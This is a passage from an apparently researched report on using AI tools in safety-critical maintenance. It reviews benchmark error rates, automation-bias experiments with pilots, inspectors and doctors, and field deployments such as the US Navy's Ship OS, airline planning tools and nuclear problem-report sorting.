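The same report includes a larger test of 450 questions drawn from one plant's application. One language model wrote the questions, and a different one graded the answers from 0 to 100. The laboratory's own assistant, which is based on GPT-4o, averaged 58.7 without retrieval, 52.7 with one search method and 46.3 with another. Retrieval improved the weakest model's score, but a site shouldn't assume that connecting a model to its documents makes the answers more accurate. It needs to test the search and the model together on those documents.

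### Schedules and work orders

Scheduling errors are different because a plan can break a rule even when every fact in it is right. *ConstraintBench* (2026) covers general planning problems, including project plans and crew assignments, but not maintenance specifically. Six models attempted 200 tasks each and broke the stated constraints 4,314 times, or 3.6 times per attempt on average. (One misunderstood rule can cause many violations, so the models made fewer separate mistakes than this suggests.)

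Project planning accounted for 1,412 of the violations, mostly because the models scheduled too little time for tasks. Another 1,346 were in crew assignment, including tasks that didn't get enough working hours. In a shipyard, either mistake could leave the crew with too little time for a pressure test and a strong temptation to cut it short.

Ordinary software can check a schedule against written limits in a fraction of a second. The safest use of a language model here is probably to turn a planner's request into a problem that a conventional optimiser solves to produce the schedule. This works only if somebody has entered the relevant constraints. If the database doesn't record that two pumps back each other up, the optimiser may schedule both to be out of service on the same afternoon.

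*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), IBM's benchmark for industrial agents, comes closer to real maintenance. It has 141 scenarios about cooling equipment in data centres. The agents can use sensor readings, failure records and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. A language model scores each attempt on whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data and verified the result. Realistic material for such tests is scarce, as only one of the 135 public industrial datasets the team examined included work orders or other operational context.

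The benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), agents tend to fail when they have to count across documents, combine several sources or follow relationships between machines that the records only imply. The night shift on Piper Alpha needed a similar link between two permits. A knowledge graph could help by storing that link, but someone would have to enter it first.

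The model can also write a small program to do the counting. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes such an agent, evaluated on chillers, and claims that the method also suits pumps and generators. A program should count more reliably than a language model reading records one by one, but it will still give the wrong total if the model writes it to count the wrong records.

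None of these benchmarks tests whether AI can draft a complete work package or match a part to its certificate. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) covers a narrower planning task, recommending a maintenance action from symbolic rules.

### Sorting errors by consequence

A misspelt word and a missing isolation step lower an average score by similar amounts. For approval, it is more useful to sort errors by how they could affect the job and how someone could catch them.

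| Error | Example | Possible consequence | Best check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | A generic limit of 55 instead of the plant's 54 | A test accepts equipment that should fail | Confirm that the document applies to this plant or aircraft |
| Outdated revision | A search that still uses last year's manual | Every affected job follows withdrawn instructions | Have software compare the revision with the current list |
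| Omitted step | No master switch in the antenna procedure | Injury or hidden damage, with a complete-looking record | Compare the draft with the whole original procedure |
| Wrong part or value | A Monel 400 stem instead of K-500 | The part fails in service | Compare the original documents, then examine the part |
| Broken constraint | Two backup pumps out of service together | No cooling if something else fails | Have software check the schedule against recorded limits |

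Software can catch most outdated revisions and broken constraints if the site keeps its records current. Omitted steps need the most human attention.

The tests provide almost no evidence of how often tools use outdated revisions. Ha and colleagues used only the July 2007 edition of the Cessna manual, so the system could not have drawn on an older one. They point out that someone must reprocess the manual after every revision. If nobody does, the tool will keep answering from the old edition, with page references that match that edition.

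To get the error rate for the escape formula, a site needs to count each kind of error on its own jobs, because these scores measure something different. A model that fails 31% of exam questions from memory may make far fewer mistakes with the manual open. It may also make more mistakes on a long work package, where it has many chances to leave something out.

### What newer models change

The newest models in CAMB date from July 2025, and its Anthropic model was Claude Opus 4. The nuclear and Cessna studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Kim's 2026 fault-diagnosis test used newer models from both companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Current models would probably do better on most of these tasks, but we won't know by how much until somebody reruns the tests.

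Newer models are unlikely to improve equally on every task. A newer model has probably learned more aviation facts, which would help with exam questions. An agent could also open page 337 itself when page 338 contains only a drawing. But a better model doesn't update an old manual or add a missing link between two pumps. Even the newer models in Kim's test made a specialist program's diagnoses worse.

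### Noticing that an approval no longer holds

Keeping approval in force depends most on noticing that something has changed since the authorised person signed. None of these benchmarks measures that, though three come close.

One AssetOpsBench scenario asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use. The chiller wasn't running for the six days before the forecast week, so its power readings were zero. The correct response is that there isn't enough data for a forecast. An agent that passes has recognised that the state of the equipment undermines the request, which is a large part of the skill needed to recognise an invalid approval. But the scenario doesn't include an approval for the agent to check.

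*PlanningBench* (2026) includes maintenance of computer systems, and its harder problems add an emergency fault that the plan has to accommodate. These problems test whether a model can set the right priorities in an emergency, but not whether it recognises that the new plan needs a new signature.

*ContractBench* (2026), the closest benchmark, tests whether agents respect conditions attached to information they received earlier in a task, including how long it stays valid and whether they must preserve it character for character. Both conditions matter in maintenance, where a tag check can go out of date and "K-500" must not become "400". But an approval usually lapses because of an event rather than after a set time, and the agent has to work out that the event affects the job.

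A suitable test wouldn't be hard to build. Researchers could give a model an approved package for the seawater valve, along with records of everything that happened after approval, and ask whether the work may continue. Some cases would include a different test pump or a stem from a different batch, while others would include only a clerical change, such as a corrected telephone number.

The release gate already catches changes in recorded items, so the test should focus on changes that appear only in prose, such as the shift-log entry "used the spare stem from the other boat". It should also include plenty of harmless changes and count false alarms. Otherwise a tool that declared every approval cancelled could get a perfect score, even though the crew would soon learn to ignore it.

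## Experiments: how well people check a machine's advice

Benchmarks give some idea of how often a tool is wrong, but not of how often reviewers miss its errors. The worked examples for the release gate use an assumed miss rate of 20% for one reviewer, but in several of the experiments below, people missed at least half of the errors.

Most participants were students, trainees or doctors. A few studies used airline pilots, but none used the staff who release equipment after maintenance.

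### Flight simulators with a faulty monitor

Research on automation bias grew out of flight simulation in the 1990s, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues watched professional pilots work with automated aids that sometimes failed. They separated two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice although other information contradicts it, as when a storekeeper accepts a tool's "match" for the wrong alloy. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when an engineer overlooks a defect in the unflagged records.

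Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

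Students without the monitor missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44, or about 40%. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none, even though the correct information was on the same screen every time.

Students who had the monitor still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. A site that measured only average accuracy would see an improvement and not notice that people were now missing problems they used to catch.

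The students underestimated the monitor. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Telling reviewers that a tool is imperfect may therefore achieve little if they still think checking is the tool's job.

Professional pilots made these mistakes too. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports that some pilots in this research programme said beforehand that they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false alert, and then did so in the simulator. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that would have justified their decisions but had not been there. An engineer could, in good faith, remember a certificate that wasn't there, which is another reason to log the documents reviewers open.

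### Does a second person help?

Skitka's next experiment compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems to imitate a co-pilot's other duties.

Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. If two people had each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, a pair would have missed only about 10%. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight benefit from working in pairs, but it would probably have detected one that large.

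A companion study at NASA found that crews of two pilots also made these errors. It had no pilots working alone for comparison, so it couldn't show whether the second pilot helped.

Checks made one after the other may work better. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied people who inspect metal for flaws without damaging it, for example with ultrasound. In one experiment, 55 participants, 40 of them trainees, checked a report on 37 flaws against the original ultrasonic images. They believed a partner had written the report, but Bertović had planted 13 errors in it: three missed flaws, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. The participants' results had fewer missed flaws and false alarms than the report, but just as many sizing errors.

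Bertović expected participants to check less carefully if they thought the partner was highly experienced, but telling them this made no difference. This may be because the partner's report was so poor that they noticed its faults. Only five participants rated the partner's work above their own. A colleague who makes one mistake in 200 jobs would probably get much less scrutiny. In a separate experiment, participants who expected somebody to check their work afterwards were as accurate as when they thought they were working alone.

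Bertović's checkers each had the original image and the tools to measure it, while Skitka's pairs shared one screen and one faulty monitor. This difference is consistent with the argument for giving a second reviewer the original documents, but comparing the two experiments isn't a direct test because they also differed in the task and the number of errors to find.

### Trainees checking a weld report

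Bertović's third study is the closest to AI-assisted maintenance. She asked 70 trainees in non-destructive testing to check a report that she had written herself but presented as automated. It covered a weld of the kind that would seal a canister of spent nuclear fuel. The trainees had the original scans and a written procedure. The weld had 36 real flaws, and the report contained seven errors: three missed flaws, two wrong sizes and two false alarms.

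The 68 trainees in the final analysis accepted an average of 3.8 of the seven errors, or 54%. All of them accepted at least one, and some also changed correct measurements to wrong ones.

Screen recordings of 44 trainees help explain this. Only 39% measured every flaw, although the procedure required it. Those who accepted more of the machine's missed flaws had zoomed in and measured less often, which suggests that many errors got through because they didn't look closely. The trainees least willing to take risks also accepted more of the machine's wrong sizes and false alarms, perhaps because agreeing with it felt safer than overruling it.

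None of the trainees had evaluated such data before, and Bertović had no group that inspected the weld without the report. The study therefore can't show how many of these errors came from automation bias and how many from inexperience.

### Doctors checking AI output

Almost all the recent experiments with professionals come from medicine. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, writes that there is little direct evidence from nuclear safety review because AI is still new there. In software engineering, *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) lists ways engineers might trust AI-written tests too much, including assuming the tool will ask for help when it needs it. But the paper only proposes how to collect data on these kinds of overreliance.

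*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. This is the closest medical equivalent to reviewing a drafted work package. The doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the factual errors, and about the same share of the omissions. At that rate, 33 to 38 of the 50 wrong recommendations in the escape example would get past the first reviewer, instead of 10. However, an engineer might read a critical work package more carefully than a doctor reads a routine patient message.

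A second language model may be no better at finding a missing step. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested models as checkers of AI-written clinical notes and found the models especially poor at noticing omissions. None of the five kinds of remedy it tried, including different prompts and repeated votes, made the models good enough to use on individual notes.

The clearest figures for AI that reads images come from a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

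| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

Other medical studies report much lower figures. According to Stein, doctors in controlled studies of decision aids changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first without AI and then with it. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, the AI's advice moved a correct estimate to the wrong side of a 25% threshold, and in 29 it corrected a wrong one.

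These percentages are shares of all cases, including the many in which the AI was right or agreed with the doctor, so they aren't miss rates for the escape formula. The share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept can be several times higher.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) provides the best evidence that professionals do better. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their own work, while five of the nine used online workers who were paid to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their usual kind of task. Maintenance inspectors might therefore check better than Skitka's students did, but the radiologists' results are a reason not to assume so.

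### When errors are rare

Machine errors were common in all of these experiments. The monitor in Skitka's first study was wrong or silent on 12% of events, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. By contrast, a good certificate-matching tool might be wrong on one certificate in 1,000.

People probably miss more errors when errors are that rare. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which people who use a reliable system find that checking rarely turns up anything and gradually stop checking. He argues that a review aid that is right 95% of the time may cause its worst failures only after users have learned this carelessness. Inspectors face a similar problem without AI. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability*, a paper on non-destructive testing, points out that inspectors must stay alert on every part even though most parts have no flaws.

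Measuring the effect directly would take more than 4,000 hours of checking. To give reviewers 50 chances to catch an error that occurs once in 1,000 certificates, an experiment would need about 50,000 certificates, at five minutes each. The measured miss rates therefore come from tools much worse than any a site would keep, and reviewers may miss a larger share of a good tool's errors.

### Time and effort

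More time seems to help only partly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts abandoned a correct judgement because of the AI's advice about 7% of the time, whether or not they were under time pressure, but their errors were larger when they were hurried.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data and corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

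If maintenance software lets a planner accept a draft with one click but requires a form to reject it, it discourages the planner from catching errors. Accepting and rejecting should take about the same effort. For example, the software could require a short reason for either.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Showing people why an AI reached its answer has a poor record of improving their decisions. In a large study of clinicians that Stein cites, accurate AI improved diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while biased AI reduced it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI came with explanations, it still reduced accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. *Engaging with AI* (2025) likewise found no significant benefit from written or visual explanations.

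An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI help for people labelling data. When the model was wrong, showing its evidence, reasoning and judgement together cut the odds of a correct label by about half. Help without the judgement caused a smaller drop, which was not statistically significant.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone. For the valve stem, a tool could show the alloy name from the certificate next to the one on the drawing, and a storekeeper could compare them in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the stem is suitable would take longer to check and could be more misleading. Neither the comparison nor the paragraph would reveal a step that the tool had left out.

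The results for confidence scores conflict. In *Engaging with AI*, people who saw the AI's confidence relied on its advice more appropriately. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people who saw a wrong judgement with a confidence score did worse than people who had no help. A score can help only if it is usually low when the answer is wrong.

A tool can also give no answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led them to miss more real problems. Some may have taken the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. A maintenance tool should therefore mark such items "not checked" instead of leaving the field blank.

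### Judging before seeing the advice

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely on AI less when they must decide before seeing its recommendation, though its own experiment tested language models, not people. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US Military Academy cadets and a sample of the public recorded an answer before they saw AI advice, but the cadets still switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%.

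*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a related method on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. When people saw the model's top two answers, they did much better on the 46 questions the model had got right, but did not improve meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong. When they instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers, this difference disappeared.

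For a work package, a reviewer could list the required isolations from the drawing before opening the AI's draft. Comparing the draft with that list should be particularly useful for catching omissions. In the Cessna antenna example, a reviewer who had first written "master switch off" would have noticed that the AI's procedure lacked it. But making the list takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for high-consequence jobs.

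### Training and planted errors

Skitka also tested simpler remedies in her experiment with pairs. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" next to each one made a significant difference. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in a journal article on pairs and individuals.

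Training may work better when people experience failures instead of only hearing about them. Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias most when the automation is deliberately made to fail during practice, although some bias remains.

A maintenance site could plant known errors in the AI drafts that reviewers see during normal work. Reviewers would then see errors more often, and the site could count how many they miss. The experiments above used planted errors only to measure checking, so it is still a guess that planting them routinely would improve it.

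The measurement would also be rough. If reviewers missed 10 of 50 planted errors, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. At 15 minutes per review, those 50 drafts would take 12.5 hours. The maintenance system would have to block every draft with a planted error, so that a missed error couldn't reach a mechanic.

The costs in the next table are mostly estimates, because the experiments concentrated on accuracy.

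| Remedy | Measured effect | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second person at the same screen | No significant reduction in errors | Twice the staff time |
| Instruction or prompt to verify | No significant reduction in errors | Almost none, but people learn to ignore it |
| Training about automation bias | A third fewer wrong instructions followed, no change in missed events | A short course, probably with refreshers |
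| Explanations | Little or no protection when the AI is wrong | Extra reading on every item |
| Confidence scores | Mixed | Little time, but false reassurance if the scores are poor |
| No answer when the tool is unsure | Less harm overall, more missed problems | Reviewers must do those items without help |
| Own judgement first | Less over-reliance, though some remains | Much of the time the tool would save |
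| Planted errors in normal work | Not measured | Review time, and resentment if staff feel tricked |

### Blame without control

If reviewers miss this many errors, requiring their signature may do more to settle who is blamed for an accident than to prevent one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

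When an engineer approves 400 AI-matched certificates in two hours, the engineer's name is on the record, even though the company bought the tool, set the workload and decided what would appear on the screen. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the related argument that safe use depends on the people who operate a system as well as on the system itself.

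Stein gives a military example from 2003, when US Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified them as threats, killing three people. The crews had the authority to decide, but a later analysis found that their training had not emphasised independent checks of the system's classifications enough. The analysis attributed the failure to development, training and organisational culture as well as to the crews.

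The usual reply is that reviewers have real authority if they have enough time, the original evidence and the power to refuse. Researchers have tested parts of this claim.

Reviewers need time to read what they check, but the pathology experts often went along with wrong advice even without time pressure. It is also hard to predict how much review a tool will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the two systems to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one's work and 29.6% of the other's.

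Access to the original evidence is the best-tested condition, but it does not ensure that people catch wrong advice. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and Bertović's trainees had the original scans, yet both groups accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

The power to refuse is the least tested, because participants in these experiments could usually reject the advice without consequence. A watch officer who refuses to sign may delay a submarine, anger a commander and turn out to be wrong. The closest evidence is the data-labelling experiment, where a little extra work reduced corrections. Pressure from a manager would presumably have a larger effect.

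The conditions in the reply are therefore necessary for a real check but do not guarantee one. Elish's criticism is most convincing when a company relies on reviewers' signatures even though it can see from its own logs that they have only seconds per item, rarely open the source documents and never refuse approval. The company should then bear at least part of the blame for an escape, because it knew the check was weak and could have changed the workload.

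### Experienced inspectors under legal liability

The participants in these experiments had little to lose. Bertović's participants were anonymous, and Skitka's were earning course credit. An aircraft engineer who signs a false release, by contrast, could lose their licence or be prosecuted.

Liability could make inspectors check more carefully. It could also make them agree with the tool more often, because an inspector who wrongly overrules the tool has to defend that decision alone, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the tool. The evidence from pilots doesn't settle this. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt personally accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

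The experiments also lasted only hours, so Bertović's trainees had no time to learn that a tool is nearly always right, or to lose the ability to evaluate scans without it. When a reading was doubtful, they could not measure the weld again or ask the welder about it, as an experienced inspector might.

People may also rely on a machine's advice less at work than in a laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, which found no detectable difference in content between notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help and notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the AI, but the trial did not measure how often they caught its mistakes.

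The NRC collects human-performance data from novices in laboratories and, separately, from licensed operators in training scenarios. A maintenance organisation could similarly test an AI tool with its own certifying staff before using it on real jobs. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers recommend including poor AI performance as well as good in such tests. Even then, the staff would know that no aircraft would fly on the basis of their signatures, so the tests might not show how carefully they check real jobs.

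## AI tools in use: what field reports and surveys show

Only organisations that already use AI tools can supply evidence from real jobs. The US Navy, several airlines and many nuclear operators now use them, but they mostly publish figures on time saved. In their announcements, they rarely say how often the tools are wrong or how often staff catch the errors.

### The US Navy's Ship OS

In December 2025 the US Navy announced a $448 million investment in the Shipbuilding Operating System, or Ship OS. The system runs on software from Palantir, a US data-analysis company, and collects data from shipyards' and suppliers' existing databases so that managers can find bottlenecks. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025), pilot projects had already cut submarine schedule planning at General Dynamics Electric Boat from 160 manual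 hours to under 10 minutes, and "material review times" at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard had fallen from weeks to under one hour.

Electric Boat mainly builds submarines, while Portsmouth maintains them, so only the Portsmouth figure is clearly about maintenance.

The 160 hours are four weeks' work for one person. The Navy doesn't say whether the 10 minutes include a planner's check of the schedule, or how much planners had to change afterwards. Even if checking took two full working days, planners would still save about 90% of the time, so the saving could be large. But these figures measure only speed, not the quality of the schedules.

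Faster planning could also create more work for the people who approve jobs. Planners have a reason to keep a schedule that takes four weeks to produce, but if it takes 10 minutes, they may redo it every morning. Any new version can move a job that a watch officer approved on the assumption that a neighbouring pump would be running, and the officer would then have to approve the job again.

### What "material review" might cover

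The Navy's announcement does not define "material review". It could mean checking that the parts for a job are in stock or on order, or comparing certificates with specifications. In defence manufacturing, a material review board decides whether to use, repair or scrap material that doesn't meet its specification.

The difference matters a lot for safety. If Ship OS wrongly lists a valve stem as in stock, the mechanic finds an empty shelf and the job is late. But if it matches a Monel 400 stem to a drawing that specifies K-500, the weaker stem could go to sea.

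Press accounts suggest different uses for Ship OS. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI* (2025) describes it as a system for organising the ordering and delivery of parts, which suggests a check on availability. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy bets on Palantir ShipOS to unclog submarine and destroyer production* describes the Portsmouth result as faster "analysis and approval of material lots". That would be much closer to material control, but the Navy's announcement doesn't mention approval.

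The Navy also gave the Electric Boat result in hours of work but the Portsmouth result in weeks, which may be mostly waiting. A review that needs two hours of attention can take three weeks if it sits in four people's inboxes. Reviewers may be checking as carefully as before if Ship OS removed only the waiting, but they may hardly be checking at all if it also removed the two hours of attention.

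The Navy also hasn't explained who approves the result. In *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025), a Navy spokesperson said that shipyards would continue to use their existing systems and that Ship OS would gather data from them. The old forms and signatures are therefore probably still in use. But the person who signs could now be relying on a Ship OS screen instead of the certificates, and the form would look the same.

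The Navy claims that the pilots show how AI can improve accuracy, but its announcement has no figures for accuracy, errors or rework. Parameter's *Palantir PLTR stock company scores 448M deal to overhaul Navy submarine fleet*, an article for investors, reports that a Palantir executive said one supplier had cut a 200-hour task to 12 seconds while improving quality by 50%. Nobody can estimate an error rate from this without knowing what the task was and how the supplier measured quality.

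### Paying for speed

Palantir's pay depends partly on results. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025) gives the example of cutting one valve's delivery time from 12 months to 10. After two years, the companies that use the software are supposed to pay for it themselves if they find it worthwhile. DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven* (2025) quotes Palantir's head of shipbuilding as saying that his company was "financially aligned" with the aim of building more boats faster.

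Paying for results is better than paying for software that nobody uses, but delivery time is a risky measure on its own because a supplier can deliver a valve sooner by inspecting it less. The Navy could reduce this risk by also basing payment on the share of valves that inspectors reject on arrival or that fail their first pressure test. The contract may already contain such a condition, but officials have publicised only the speed targets.

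Newer results appear scarce. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys Artificial Intelligence System to Accelerate Columbia and Virginia Submarine* reports that the Navy's May 2026 shipbuilding plan gives the same two pilot results and sets a goal of adding more shipbuilders and suppliers by the end of the year. The manufacturer Keel, one of the first suppliers chosen to use Ship OS, expects the software to speed up its schedules, but its announcement gives no results.

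### Late submarines

The Navy has good reasons to want faster attack submarine maintenance. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (August 2026) found that the Navy lost more than 15,000 operational days between fiscal years 2016 and 2025 because maintenance ran late or active submarines were waiting for a place in a shipyard. Keeping those submarines and their crews cost about $3.4 billion. The public shipyards finished about 11% of major maintenance periods on time, and the average length of these periods grew from 744 days in the first half of the decade to 809 in the second.

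The backlog persisted in April 2026, when the commander of US submarine forces said that 17 submarines were in major maintenance, against a target of 10. *U.S. Navy pushing predictive maintenance, data analytics to improve fleet readiness* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026) reports that his command now has a team on duty around the clock to deal with stopped work and shifting priorities. When a release gate suspends a job, such a team could find the missing part or the right engineer within hours. It could also pressure an officer who has a good reason not to sign.

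According to GAO, a Los Angeles-class submarine costs about $220,000 a day to crew and support, whether or not it can sail. An officer who holds one in port for another day because a valve may be faulty also knows that the fleet is already short of submarines. None of the experiments on automation bias put participants under that kind of pressure.

The audit can't show whether Ship OS helps, because its data end in September 2025, before the launch. The time that active submarines spent waiting for a shipyard had already fallen from a peak of 1,518 days in fiscal year 2022 to 166 in 2025. A low figure for 2026 would mostly continue that improvement, but Ship OS could easily get too much credit for it. The Navy's forecasts also deserve some caution, because in 2018 it expected to eliminate both this waiting time and the maintenance backlog by the end of fiscal year 2023, and it achieved neither.

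### Airline planning tools

Aer Lingus is introducing a planning tool called AISmartPlan after a three-month trial. According to Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning*, the tool uses flight schedules, aircraft availability and staffing limits to assign technicians to aircraft. Planners can change the plan by dragging jobs on the screen. The airline's planning manager said work that used to take hours each day now takes minutes, "with far greater confidence in the outcome".

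In the Italian text of the announcement, MD80.it's *IAG annuncia l'implementazione di AISmartPlan presso Aer Lingus* (2026), the manager instead claims that the results are more reliable. This is a stronger claim than confidence, which is how the planners feel. Aer Lingus could measure reliability, for example by counting jobs that started late or had no suitably authorised engineer, but neither version includes such a count.

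A plan can look efficient and still weaken a safety check. For example, an AI planning tool might assign an independent inspection to the engineer who did the work because that engineer is already at the aircraft. Ordinary software can block this assignment if someone has entered a rule against it.

AISmartPlan's founder says he has always aimed to automate maintenance planning completely. Planners can still adjust the plan, so the tool mostly advises. If Aer Lingus stopped reviewing the plans, the same software would act on its own, and the time savings would appear even greater.

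Alaska Airlines (2026) has adopted a similar platform, Tailsight, after nearly two years of joint development. Planners use it to generate, compare and refine plans, and the airline wants it to improve the use of labour and parts and cut the time aircraft spend on the ground. Alaska has also invested in Tailsight and stands to gain if other airlines buy the software, which is a reason to seek independent figures.

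Some newer tools process work packages. AviationPros' *MRO-PRO Announces New Line Maintenance Improvement Contract with Airhub Aviation* describes an AI function that reads incoming work packages and transfers their contents into a maintenance company's software. MRO-PRO, which sells the function, says it removes repetitive administrative work. But copying can omit a step, such as the master switch step in the Cessna antenna example, and the announcement gives no error rate.

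Lufthansa Technik, a large aircraft maintenance company, has a tool that looks for recurring faults. According to Aviation Week's *Lufthansa Technik Debuts Aviatar’s First AI Tool*, it recognises when logbook entries concern the same component and files them under the correct aircraft system. This could help the engineer who signs a release, because three differently worded entries about one serious fault can look like three small faults. But if the tool misfiles an entry, the pattern becomes harder to see. Aircraft IT (2025) carries an account from TUI Airline, which is working with more than 20 airlines to improve the tool. Their involvement shows wide interest in the tool, but it doesn't show how many repeat faults the tool misses.

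### False alerts

Predictive maintenance tools alert an airline when a part seems likely to fail. Boeing describes how operators act on such alerts by removing parts before they break. Safran, a French manufacturer of aircraft equipment, monitored more than 600,000 flights at 10 airlines while it developed its own service. But the company gave no figures for reductions in delays or downtime, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Safran launches FleetLife predictive maintenance service for aircraft*.

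Some predictive maintenance alerts are false. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) reports that maintenance companies are changing their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

An invented example shows why this balance is difficult. An airline monitors 1,000 parts, of which 10 are about to fail. On a sensitive setting, the tool flags 9 of the 10 but also 5% of the 990 sound parts. On a strict setting, it flags 7 of the 10 and only 1% of the sound parts.

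| Setting | Failing parts found | Failing parts missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | about 50 | 15% |
| Strict | 7 | 3 | about 10 | 41% |

On the sensitive setting, technicians would find nothing wrong after about five in six alerts. They might then start to ignore alerts, which is the opposite of automation bias but can be just as dangerous. False alerts may also lead to unnecessary repairs, during which technicians could make mistakes such as fitting the wrong bolt.

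Changing to the strict setting would remove most of the false alerts but triple the number of missed failures. An airline could easily overlook that increase. Workshop tests reveal false alerts by finding no fault in the removed parts, but the airline learns about a missed failure only when the part breaks. If a mechanic happens to replace the part first during a routine overhaul, the airline may never find out.

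### Nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have gone further than airlines or navies in using AI to sort reports of problems. At an industry conference covered by the trade magazine POWER, Bradley Fox, who runs Nuclearn, a company that sells AI to nuclear plants, said each reactor produces 5,000 to 7,000 such reports a year. He also said almost every US nuclear utility and the whole Canadian fleet used AI for this work, though a chart from his company put the figure at about 80% of North American operators. Both claims come from a seller. Idaho National Laboratory has described one US utility that was using the laboratory's MIRACLE tools by August 2024.

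*AI in Nuclear Operations*, by the consultancy ScottMadden, gives the broadest count, covering more than 60 AI deployments at more than 10 US nuclear operators. About 60% were in active use but had no quantified operating benefit. Engineers, planners and managers reported saving time, but few utilities could put a value on it.

ScottMadden sells advice on this problem, so it has an interest in finding that utilities need help. Its research draws partly on a survey with Idaho National Laboratory, completed in February 2026, but its article doesn't separate the survey results from its own interviews. The 60% may include useful tools without a measured benefit, and the remaining 40% aren't necessarily successes, because the count includes pilots.

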